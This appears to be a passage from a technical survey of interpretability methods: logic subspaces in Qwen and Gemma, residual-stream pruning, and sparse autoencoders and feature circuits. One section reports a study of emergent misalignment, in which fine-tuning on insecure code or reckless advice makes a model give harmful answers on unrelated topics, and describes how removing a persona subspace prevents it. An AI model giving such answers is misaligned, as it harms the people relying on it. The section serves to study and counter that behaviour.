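Every problem has a rule, a fact and a conclusion, and the model should answer 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it doesn't. In one problem, the rule is that if a desk is cool, then it is pink, the fact is that the desk is pink, and the conclusion is that the desk is cool. The right answer is 2, because a desk can be pink without being cool. Problems with a rule "if A, then B" can take four forms.

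| Form | The fact | The conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| modus ponens | A | B | yes |
| denying the antecedent | not A | not B | no |
| affirming the consequent | B | A | no |
| modus tollens | not B | not A | yes |

To judge validity, the model has to combine whether the fact is about A or B with whether it is a denial, because neither determines validity alone. Each form also has a version where the rule ends in a negation, so that the word "not" provides no clue. With 48 sets of content, 14 families of wording and two vocabularies, this makes 10,752 problems. Kean and Boix-Adsera removed 32 in which a noun and a verb had the same stem, leaving 10,720.

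They trained the subspaces on ordinary words in 11 of the 14 families, then tested them on three sets of 256 problems. The first set has new content in familiar wordings. The second uses the three remaining families, such as rules stating that one set is a subset of another. The third replaces the words with pronounceable nonwords, so knowledge of the world can't help.

A rank-2 subspace was enough at layer 22 of Qwen, and a rank-1 subspace was enough at layer 21 of Gemma. Averaged over the two models, ablating the subspace lowered accuracy from 0.99 to 0.51 on new content, where chance is 0.5, and from 0.97 to about 0.5 on the other two sets. Keeping only the subspace left accuracy at 0.99 on new content and 0.96 on the other two sets.

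The control tasks showed the reverse pattern. Ablation left performance unchanged, while retention reduced it to chance or below. These tasks included word recall, factual questions, one-digit multiplication and a version of the Stroop test, where the model has to name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour. When the models continued a Wikipedia passage, ablation barely changed their next-token probabilities, but retention changed them a great deal.

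The control results are less impressive on their own than they look. Removing two typical directions out of 4,096 does little to most tasks, and two numbers per token leave little room to encode a list of 48 words. The finding that needs explaining is that logic, unlike the other tasks, fails when these directions are removed and still works when only they are kept. The nonword result is the most informative of the three, because a subspace fitted to examples about desks and trains would not be expected to work for invented words unless it encodes something more abstract than the content.

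### The verdict or the reasoning?

Kean and Boix-Adsera read their results as evidence of a "core machinery for logic", comparable to a network in the human brain that responds to formal reasoning. But the first 22 layers of Qwen run on the full residual stream before the intervention. Retention therefore shows that what the later layers need from layer 22 fits into two dimensions per token. If the model has already computed its answer by then, the subspace may contain that answer and none of the reasoning behind it.

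This seems likely in Qwen. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a layer's activations, distinguished valid from invalid arguments almost perfectly by layer 21, one layer before the rank-2 subspace. A straight line separates the two groups inside that subspace.

It is more plausible that reasoning is still in progress in Gemma, because its rank-1 subspace is at layer 21 and the probes only became near-perfect by layer 24. In a rank-2 logic subspace from about the same depth, the states also cluster by the form of the argument, so they contain some information beyond the verdict. Reasoning could still be in progress even with a rank of 1, because the subspace holds one number at each token and later layers can combine these numbers across the prompt's several dozen tokens.

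In Qwen's last tested layer, the rank-2 subspace holds only the choice between the digits 1 and 2, rather than a verdict. Ablating the subspace cut accuracy on two-choice factual questions to 0% when the labels were 1 and 2, but did not lower accuracy when they were A and B. Guessing would score 50%, and any answer outside the permitted labels counts as wrong, so 0% suggests that the model stopped answering with the digits at all. In Gemma's last tested layer, ablation lowered accuracy with every format, but more with digits.

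At layer 22, however, the subspace is not a general channel for the digits 1 and 2, because accuracy on factual questions with those labels survived the ablation. Logic accuracy fell to chance rather than to zero, which suggests that the models still answered 1 or 2 but their choice no longer depended on the argument. Deeper in Qwen, other tasks begin to work when the rank-2 logic subspace is retained, first telling sentences from strings of nonwords at layer 26, then word recall at layer 30. This would be expected if the subspaces found at later layers increasingly carry the answer, which all these tasks give in the same format.

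Performance on multi-step deduction, a control task, fell under both ablation and retention. The model sees facts about invented categories, such as that all blints are snicks and Hannah is a blint, and must say whether Hannah is a snick. Questions take up to three steps to answer. Because ablation hurt performance, the task must share something with the syllogisms, but it also needs more than the shared part, since retention hurt performance too. Both results would fit if the tasks share a signal for "the conclusion follows" and longer deductions are still unfinished at the layer where retention removes everything else.

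Qwen's deduction scores are hard to interpret, however, because the intact model scores only 0.736 (Gemma scores 0.989). Qwen scored 0.998 on an earlier version of the test, but every false statement in that version named a category missing from the premises, so all 800 questions could be answered correctly by checking whether the category appeared there.

Better probes would not settle whether the subspace holds the verdict or the reasoning. In the middle layers of both models, probes can also decode which proposition the fact is about and whether it is a denial, but the models may not use this information. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports an example in small models trained on bracket sequences. Probes could decode each bracket's nesting depth, yet removing the corresponding directions from the residual stream had a negligible effect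 on behaviour. Removing them from the vectors that attention heads use to match tokens did disrupt attention, so the result depends on where the directions are removed.

An interchange intervention could separate the possibilities. It would copy the subspace from a source run, on an argument that affirms the consequent, into a base run, on an argument that denies the antecedent. Both arguments are invalid.

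| What the subspace carries | The argument after the swap | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| the verdict | still "invalid" | 2 |
| only which proposition the fact is about | not B, so not A | 1 |
| only whether the fact is a denial | A, so B | 1 |
| both of these | B, so A | 2 |

An answer of 1 would be strong evidence that the reasoning is unfinished, because neither run contains the verdict "valid". An answer of 2 would mean that the subspace could hold either the verdict or both ingredients. To distinguish these, a further search could look within the subspace for a part that swaps only one ingredient, which would not exist if the subspace held only the verdict. Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest a similar comparison between their subspaces and those that distributed alignment search finds for known logical variables. A swap between a prompt where 1 means valid and one where 1 means invalid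 would distinguish the verdict from the digit.

### What the rank depends on

In both models the smallest sufficient rank fell sharply with depth. At an early layer, the stream still has to carry the words of the premises and whatever later layers will use to relate them. Once the model has combined these into a verdict, a few dimensions are enough. The rank of 2 is therefore a result for layer 22, and the same model needs a higher rank for the same behaviour at earlier layers. Logic also separates cleanly from the control tasks only at certain layers. Kean and Boix-Adsera propose removing the parts of the logic subspace that several tasks share, which might give a subspace at every layer whose ablation destroys only logic.

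As with masks, the rank also depends on how much loss the researcher accepts. MVS reports the smallest rank that reaches a chosen threshold on a scale where guessing scores 0 and the intact model scores 1. At a threshold of 90%, a subspace must reach an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.49, or about 0.94, on the syllogisms, which is 5 points below the intact models. For Qwen on multi-step deduction, the same threshold is an accuracy of 0.71, only about 2 points below the intact model. Accuracy on two-choice questions is also a lenient measure. The subspaces that recover almost all of the logic accuracy fail badly at predicting ordinary text.

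Like the size of a learned mask, the rank is only an upper bound on the number of dimensions the behaviour needs. The search can also fail completely. If the intact model puts all its probability on the answer 1, and the altered model splits it equally between 1 and 2, the KL divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. When V started as purely random numbers, training got stuck at this value at most layers, so V starts among the principal components instead. Even so, at layers 6 to 14 of Qwen the search stalled near ln 2 at every rank tested.

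Kean and Boix-Adsera connect this failure with an outlier among Qwen's 4,096 coordinates, which carries 99.98% of the stream's variance from layer 6 onwards. Much of that variance comes from the first token, which tends to attract attention whatever it contains. When they forced the outlier and a second large coordinate into the subspace and learned only the remaining k − 2 directions, the KL divergence at layer 6 fell from about 0.67 to 0.0034. Without this fix, the failed runs would have looked like evidence that logic needs a higher rank at those layers. Yet the successful subspaces in later layers overlap with these two coordinates no more than expected by chance, so nearly all the variance can lie along directions the task does not need there.

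Even an exact minimum would only be the rank sufficient for the task. Removing all readable information about a variable is a different goal, and Jiang found that it can take hundreds of directions.

### Four directions for a persona

Emergent misalignment is a behaviour with no short list of permitted answers. It occurs when fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless financial advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) traced much of this effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to at most four directions at each of three layers, in a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions.

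Nadaf extracted the directions before any harmful fine-tuning. The model first wrote a response under a neutral instruction. It then processed that same response twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as careful. Since the words were identical, the difference in activations reflects what the model had been told about the writer. A singular value decomposition of many such differences gave the subspace. Subspaces from medicine, finance, sport and code had a squared overlap of about one half, compared with less than a thousandth for random subspaces.

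Nadaf projected these directions out of the residual stream at layers 18, 24 and 30 throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, then switched the projection off for the test. A second model, acting as judge, rated 0.0% of the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions as misaligned. The share was 27.7% after fine-tuning without the projection, and 27.5% after fine-tuning with random directions of the same rank projected out.

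The same projection was much less effective when applied to a model that had already become misaligned, lowering the rate by about a third, from 27.9% to 17.7%. The subspace therefore appears necessary for the behaviour to form under this training procedure, but much of the behaviour remains if the subspace is removed afterwards.

Nadaf also tested whether the subspace could produce misalignment in the original model, by adding only its leading direction to the stream. Adding it at 10% of the state's typical length had no effect, while adding it at 30% made 45.4% of answers misaligned. Random directions of the same length produced no misaligned answers in this range. Nadaf therefore calls the subspace sufficient, but this test is easier to pass than retention because the other 5,119 dimensions remain in place and supply the answer's grammar and subject matter, which four directions could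 not carry.

Nadaf fixed the rank at four in advance, so four is not a measured minimum either. The injection shows that one direction can trigger the behaviour, but nobody tested whether removing only one or two directions would prevent it.

It is also unclear what the projection removed. With the projection applied during training, the model's rate of giving the kind of reckless financial advice found in its training data fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The subspace may therefore carry the ability to adopt any bad character rather than misalignment specifically. The random comparison also has a weakness, because the model's activations vary much more along the persona directions than along random ones. A fairer control would remove directions along which the activations vary about as much.

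### Keeping every behaviour at once

Compression instead looks for a subspace that preserves everything a model can do. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) narrows the residual stream. It rotates the state at each layer so that its coordinates are the principal components, then deletes the coordinates with the least variance, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices.

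The neighbouring weight matrices can absorb any rotation of the residual stream, so only deleting dimensions changes the model's output. With a quarter of their parameters removed, Llama-2 70B and OPT 66B kept 99% of their accuracy on standard benchmarks, and the smaller Phi-2 kept 90%.

Those models date from 2022 and 2023, and pruning degraded a newer one more. *IrekoGPT* (Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) reports perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. After SliceGPT removed 30% of the width, perplexity rose from 5.47 to 8.52 for Llama-2-7B, but from 6.24 to 19.41 for Llama-3.1-8B. This may be because newer models train on far more text and so leave less of the stream unused.

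IrekoGPT keeps all the rotated coordinates in one model and lets the user choose the width at run time. To do this, it computes the principal components from activations at several widths and refits one weight matrix per layer. With 35% of the width removed, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 29.05, compared with 57.19 for plain truncation of the same kind of model. A SliceGPT model built for that width reached 27.02, so making the width adjustable raises perplexity only slightly, but both results are far above the original model's 6.24.

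Variance is also a poor guide to what the model needs. Suppose one direction has a variance of 9 but the output is hardly sensitive to it, with a sensitivity of 0.01, while another has a variance of 1 and a sensitivity of 1. SliceGPT would delete the second. The expected damage is roughly the product of the two numbers, 0.09 for the first direction and 1 for the second, so deleting the first is much safer. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, extend this idea to whole subspaces. They choose the directions U to delete by minimising

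Tr(UᵀCU UᵀHU)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, C records how strongly the activations extend along each direction, and H estimates how quickly the output's KL divergence grows when the state moves.

This is hard to minimise directly, so the method takes the eigenvectors of τC + H/τ with the smallest eigenvalues, for five values of τ, and keeps the best candidate. In the example, τ = 1 gives the two directions scores of 9.01 and 2, so the method deletes the second. With τ = 0.1, the scores are 1 and 10.1, so it deletes the first, which has the lower product.

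Removing 30% of the width of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct raised its perplexity from 11.76 to 30.14 with this method and to 57.17 with SliceGPT. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still showed heavy losses on tests that require longer answers: school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and prompts with explicit formatting instructions (IFEval).

| Width removed | GSM8K, SliceGPT | GSM8K, output-aware | IFEval, SliceGPT | IFEval, output-aware |
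|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.3% | 85.3% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| 10% | 80.3% | 81.4% | 63.4% | 65.8% |
| 30% | 52.8% | 55.1% | 42.7% | 44.2% |

Removing ten percent of this model's width, about 410 directions, lowers its IFEval score by almost 9 points even with the better method. Qwen, by contrast, kept its logic accuracy when 4,094 directions were removed at layer 22. Part of the gap arises because compression removes directions at every layer, so errors accumulate, while the logic experiment removes them at only one. The rest can arise even if each behaviour needs very few directions, because 2,048 behaviours with just two directions of their own would fill a stream of 4,096 dimensions.

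The choice of text matters here as much as the choice of prompts does for a single task. For the two tests in the table, Thrash and colleagues replaced their usual web text with example conversations and measured sensitivity only on the assistant's replies, because a model may rely on different directions when generating an answer than when predicting a web page.

The compression method most similar to MVS is from *Learning Functional Subspaces for Neural Network Compression* (Bini, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). It also uses a QR decomposition and the KL divergence to the intact model, but it trains on general text and learns a separate subspace for each linear layer, or for each group of layers with the same input. The residual stream keeps its full width. A square layer of width 4,096 that loses 70% of its parameters this way keeps a rank of about 614, because the two thin matrices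 that replace it have 2 × 4,096 parameters per direction.

Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 10.9 with 70% of the parameters in its linear layers removed, compared with 5.5 for the intact model and 86.3 for SliceGPT at the same compression. Before training, when the subspaces came from activation statistics, perplexity was 222.8. Training didn't change the ranks, so the entire improvement came from choosing better directions.

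## How does a sparse dictionary split the residual stream into parts?

Every method so far looks for at most as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions. Dictionary learning looks for many more, using the model's states on a large body of general text. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write each state as

x ≈ b + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + … + f_n(x) d_n

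where x is the state, b is a fixed vector, each d_i is a direction of length 1, and f_i(x) is zero or positive. A direction together with its activation f_i(x) is a latent. The dictionary is overcomplete, which means that n is larger than the number of dimensions, and it is sparse if only a few latents are active (above zero) on any one input.

Without sparsity, the split is not unique. Take three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and d_3 = (−0.5, −0.87). They add up to zero, so the state (1, 0) equals d_1, but also 2d_1 + d_2 + d_3, 3d_1 + 2d_2 + 2d_3, and so on. Requiring the fewest terms leaves only d_1.

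Finding the sparsest sum exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Bricken and colleagues instead use an approximation, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). They had tried several stronger algorithms, but worried that these might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot access. An SAE is less likely to do so because it is about as simple as one of the model's own MLP layers.

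### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes the activations from the state, and the decoder adds up the directions:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of W_dec are the directions d_i, and each row of W_enc detects one latent. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_n).

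The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the state. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages using many latents at once. The directions must keep length 1, because otherwise training could halve the penalty by doubling every direction and halving every activation, without making the activations any sparser.

Suppose the encoder's rows equal the three directions in the plane and its biases are zero. For the state d_1, the encoder computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0, so the decoder rebuilds d_1 exactly. For d_1 + d_2, it computes 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after ReLU the decoder returns only half of the state. Other weights can fix this case, but no single set of weights is right for every pair, because the correct formula for f_1 is different on the two sides of d_1. In thousands of dimensions, the directions overlap much less than at 120 degrees, so the encoder's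 errors stay small as long as few latents are active together.

Barez and colleagues trace the method back to decades of work on sparse coding. Its use on language models grew rapidly from the autumn of 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. One of their latents responds only to apostrophes, and ablating it mainly lowers the score of "s" as the next token. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer.

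Within a year, the dictionaries had grown a hundredfold. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream. The main obstacle at this size was dead latents, which stop activating during training and never recover. Without precautions, up to 90% of latents died. Gao and colleagues reduced this to 7% by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that gives dead latents something to reconstruct. They also found that a larger language model needs a larger dictionary to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active latents.

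### L1, top-k and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty makes activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose that a latent's correct activation is a, its actual activation is f, and its direction is perpendicular to the others. The SAE then minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, every active latent comes out 0.1 too low. The encoder cannot easily avoid this, because a ReLU can screen out small false activations only by lowering the bias, which also lowers the correct ones.

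Gao and colleagues drop the penalty and use a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), an SAE study of reasoning models, also uses top-k to avoid shrinkage.

A fixed k gives every token the same number of latents, however much information its state holds. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. With an average of 32 active latents per token, this method reconstructed the states of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B more accurately than ordinary top-k.

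*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gave each latent its own threshold θ_i. Its activation function, JumpReLU, sets readings below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, whatever their size. Like the count of open switches in a mask, this penalty has no useful gradient on a single input, but its average over many inputs changes smoothly with the threshold. Raising a threshold slightly turns the latent off on inputs whose readings were just above it, which lowers the penalty by λ and adds some reconstruction error on each. Training estimates the gradient of this trade-off from readings in a narrow window around the threshold. If the directions are perpendicular and the readings correct, losing a reading of θ adds θ² to the error, so the threshold settles at √λ.

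The following table compares the rules on two inputs with four latents each, again with perpendicular directions and correct readings.

| Rule | Readings 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | Readings 1.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1, λ = 0.2 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 |
| top-k, k = 2 | 1.0, 0.8, 0, 0 | 1.0, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 1.0, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, λ = 0.25, so θ = 0.5 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 1.0, 0, 0, 0 |

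Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU dictionaries reconstructed the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B at least as well as top-k dictionaries with the same number of active latents, and often slightly better. Both kinds had a few latents that were active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Such latents tend to be hard to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,000.

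A better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy doesn't guarantee a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could rebuild every state perfectly with a single active latent, using a separate direction for each possible state, but such a dictionary would be useless for interpretation.

### From a dictionary to a behaviour

A trained dictionary covers everything the model does on general text, so researchers still have to find the latents that matter for one behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues did this with an interchange intervention on the task where a model must work out who receives a gift. They changed the recipient's name in a second prompt and copied chosen latents from that run into the original one:

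x → x + Σ (f_i,source − f_i,base) d_i

The sum runs over the chosen latents only. An existing circuit-discovery algorithm ordered the latents so that patching the next one usually brought the output closer to that of the second prompt. At one layer of Pythia-410M, patching latents reached a given closeness with fewer directions than patching principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the advantage comes from sparsity rather than from the larger number of directions. But sparser dictionaries also left a larger gap between the patched output and that of the second prompt, even after every latent was patched.

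Testing latents one at a time is slow. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, replaced it with an estimate that covers all latents together. They first splice the SAE into the model's forward pass, by rewriting the state as

x = b + f_1(x) d_1 + … + f_n(x) d_n + ε(x)

where ε(x) = x − x̂ is the error term, whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild. Because the error term is included, the state is exactly what it was and the model's output doesn't change. The difference is that each activation f_i is now a separate variable in the computation, with its own gradient.

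Marks and colleagues treat ε = x − x̂ as a constant when they compute the gradients for the latents. Otherwise, raising f_i would raise x̂ and lower ε by the same amount, the state would stay the same, and every latent would appear to have no effect.

Next, each latent gets a score. Let g be a number that measures the behaviour, such as log P("are") − log P("is") for prompts that begin with "The teacher" or "The teachers". The indirect effect of latent i is the change in g when the model runs on one prompt with f_i set to its value on the other. Marks and colleagues had 19 dictionaries with 32,768 latents each, so measuring every effect separately would take a great many runs. Attribution patching estimates them all from two forward passes and one backward pass:

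effect of latent i ≈ (∂g/∂f_i) × (f_i,patch − f_i,clean)

The estimate assumes that g changes linearly with f. If g = f², with f = 0 on the clean prompt and f = 1 on the other, the true effect is 1. The estimate is 0, because the slope at f = 0 is zero. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most of the network but underestimated effects in the earliest parts. They therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values, a method called integrated gradients. In the example, with points at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, this gives an estimate of 1.1.

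Even exact scores can miss two latents that back each other up, because removing either one alone has no effect. A ranking would discard them both. The alternative is to learn a mask over the latents, as in pruning:

x → x + Σ (1 − z_i)(f̄_i − f_i) d_i

Here z_i is the switch for latent i and f̄_i is its reference value, such as its mean. Training adjusts all the switches together, so closing one of the two makes the other matter. But training the mask requires running the model many more times than a single backward pass does.

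Either way, the last step is to test whether the chosen latents are sufficient, by ablating all the others, and whether they are necessary, by ablating only them.

### Subject and verb in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues applied the procedure to verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using four kinds of sentence. In the simplest, the verb directly follows the subject ("The parents … are"). In the hardest, another noun comes between them ("The athlete that the managers like … does"). They kept every latent and error term whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold. They call the result a sparse feature circuit, whose nodes are latents or error terms at particular token positions.

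To measure sufficiency, they set everything outside the circuit C to its mean and computed

faithfulness = (g(C) − g(∅)) / (g(M) − g(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every node at its mean. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full effect, and 0 means that it does no better than the means alone. The means come from the same kind of sentence at the same token position, so the circuit only has to carry what differs between prompts, chiefly the number of the subject. This makes the test easier than Kean and Boix-Adsera's retention around a neutral mean.

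Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half of it. This comparison overstates the latents' advantage, because some of the nodes are error terms, each a vector of 512 numbers, whereas a neuron is a single number. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error terms from the circuits, performance fell sharply. The latents' advantage is clearer in the test of necessity. Ablating only a few nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with every error term left in place, whereas doing the same with neurons took hundreds.

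To read the circuit for sentences with a relative clause by hand, the researchers raised the threshold until it had 86 nodes. Its faithfulness was 0.21, so it explains about a fifth of the effect. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect where the relative clause begins and ends. The model uses these boundary detectors to move the subject's number to the end of the clause, where a last group of latents promotes the matching verb form. The circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The secretaries near the cars", shares over 85% of its latents with this one.

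The most convincing use of the method doesn't depend on faithfulness. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender perfectly predicted profession. They found a circuit of 67 latents behind the classifier's decisions, read the contexts that activate each one, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. They set those 55 to zero, then tested the classifier on men and women from both professions. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

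| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% |

Removing 55 neurons gave only 75.5% accuracy on profession, even though the researchers chose those neurons using balanced data that the other method never used. Almost none of the neurons made sense to people, so nobody could have chosen them by judgement.

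### Later uses of latent circuits

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) disputes the comparison with neurons, stating the opposite conclusion in its title. One reason to expect a different result is that Marks and colleagues count any coordinate as a neuron, including those of the residual stream and attention outputs. Neurons inside an MLP are a stronger baseline because they are more likely to be individually interpretable.

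Barez and colleagues describe a variant of the dictionary called a transcoder, which uses sparse latents to predict an MLP's output from its input rather than to reconstruct a vector from itself. Researchers can then trace a circuit from latent to latent through the MLP's nonlinearity. Barez and colleagues also survey circuit discovery with replacement models, in which such dictionaries replace parts of the original network.

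*Sparse Feature Circuits* follows latents through all parts of the network, but the same method can be applied to the residual stream alone. The forum post *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream* ablated latents one by one in each layer and recorded which latents changed in the next. This produced chains of latents that concern the same thing, such as being inside brackets. On a prompt where the model gave a closing bracket a probability of 42.2%, ablating the whole bracket chain reduced it to zero, while ablating an arbitrary chain of the same length lowered it by only 3 percentage points. For a chain about words beginning with C, however, the arbitrary chain did just as much damage to the top prediction. Keeping only the bracket chain and setting every other latent to zero ruined the output, so the chain is necessary on that prompt but far from sufficient. Setting the other latents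 to zero probably made this second test harsher, since Marks and colleagues got usable output from small circuits when they set the other nodes to their means.

### Training the dictionary on the model's output

An ordinary SAE learns to rebuild the state, and its loss treats an error in any direction as equally bad. As with compression, this is a poor guide to what the model needs. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the output instead. They replace the state with x̂, leave out the error term, run the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and minimise

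KL divergence between the two outputs + λ(f_1 + … + f_n).

This loss doesn't require x̂ to resemble x, so the dictionary could learn directions that produce the right output through computations the model doesn't normally use. To discourage this, a second version adds the reconstruction error at all later layers to the loss, which pushes the activations there to stay close to the originals.

Braun and colleagues compared three dictionaries for a middle layer of GPT-2 small, chosen because they worsen the model's predictions by about the same amount. The intact model's loss is 3.139.

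| Training | Active latents per token | Latents in use overall | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| rebuild the state | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| match the output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

More than half of the latents that an ordinary SAE activates on a token may rebuild parts of the state that hardly affect the output. Giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice the training data did not noticeably close the gap.

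As Braun and colleagues feared, the dictionary trained only to match the output left the states in later layers much further from the original ones, and training again from a different random start gave quite different latents. Many different dictionaries can apparently produce the same output, so finding one is weak evidence about what the model itself uses. Adding the later layers to the loss fixed both problems but used about nine more latents per token. Both forms of end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. Neither selects latents for a particular behaviour, because the KL divergence is computed over general text.

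*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the dictionary fixed and adjusts the language model to it with low-rank updates. This may make the dictionary fit better, but any circuits found afterward belong to the adjusted model.

### Why a count of latents is not a count of dimensions

A circuit of 86 latents may span fewer than 86 dimensions, so its size is not directly comparable to the 20 directions that Prakash and colleagues found for a pointer, or the two that Kean and Boix-Adsera found for logic. The three directions at 120 degrees, for example, are three latents but span only two dimensions. Two latents can even share a single dimension. Activations are never negative, so a direction that means "singular" at one end and "plural" at the other needs two latents, one for each end.

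Ablating a latent also differs from removing its direction. Projecting out d_1 = (1, 0) deletes the first coordinate of every state. This unintentionally changes d_2 = (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87), which is only 0.87 of its original length. Ablating latent 1 subtracts f_1 d_1, which is zero whenever the latent is inactive. The next table assumes that the encoder computes the correct activations.

| State | After ablating latent 1 | After projecting out d_1 |
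|---|---|---|
| d_1 = (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| d_2 = (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0.87) |
| d_1 + d_2 = (0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0.87) |

Projecting out d_1 and d_2 removes the whole plane they span, including d_3, but ablating latents 1 and 2 leaves a state equal to d_3 unchanged.

A set of latents therefore has no single subspace in the sense of the earlier sections. If five latents are active on one token, the rebuilt state lies (apart from the fixed vector b) in the five-dimensional subspace they span, but five others may be active on the next token. The encoder determines which latents are active by applying a nonlinear function to the entire state. Keeping latent i passes on one number, but that number may depend on directions other than d_i.

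*Sparse Feature Circuits* also counts nodes across several layers and token positions, and in attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream, whereas Prakash and colleagues count directions at a single layer and a single token. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the same latent at two positions counts twice.

To get a dimension, a researcher can compute the rank of the chosen directions at one layer and repeat the retention and ablation tests on their span. The collateral damage is usually smaller with real dictionaries than in the plane. Projecting out 100 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space leaves any other random direction with about 99% of its length. But learned directions are not random, and Braun and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs produce clusters of latents with similar directions, which tend to represent related things. If two directions have an inner product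 of 0.8, projecting out one leaves the other with only 0.6 of its length, so the latents most similar to the removed ones lose the most.

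## What do sparse dictionaries leave out or distort?

A search for the latents behind a behaviour can only pick from those in the dictionary. The dictionary does not capture part of every state, and the latents it contains depend on the loss function and random seed used in training as well as on the model.

### Reconstruction error

The error term ε = x − x̂ is nicknamed "dark matter". Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether it has any structure. They collected about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models running on ordinary text, then fitted a linear map to predict an SAE's error from the activation. On held-out activations, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, averaged over coordinates, depending on the dictionary. A similar fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's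 squared length.

We would expect predictable error if the dictionary lacked latents for some directions. If it omits a direction u completely, the error contains uuᵀx, which is a linear function of x. If the encoder instead activates the wrong latents, the error depends on x in a more complicated way that a linear map cannot fully reproduce.

Widening the dictionary shrinks the predictable part. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the rest stayed about the same size as long as the number of active latents was fixed. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the total share of variance left unexplained followed this curve, as reported by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*:

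0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

Increasing the number of latents, n, from 16,384 to about a million lowers the unexplained share from 31% to 22%. If the curve holds, adding more latents would never bring it below 18.6%, though this limit is an extrapolation and hasn't been proven. Gao and colleagues needed a similar constant for their own dictionaries and suggested that part of each state is dense noise with no sparse structure.

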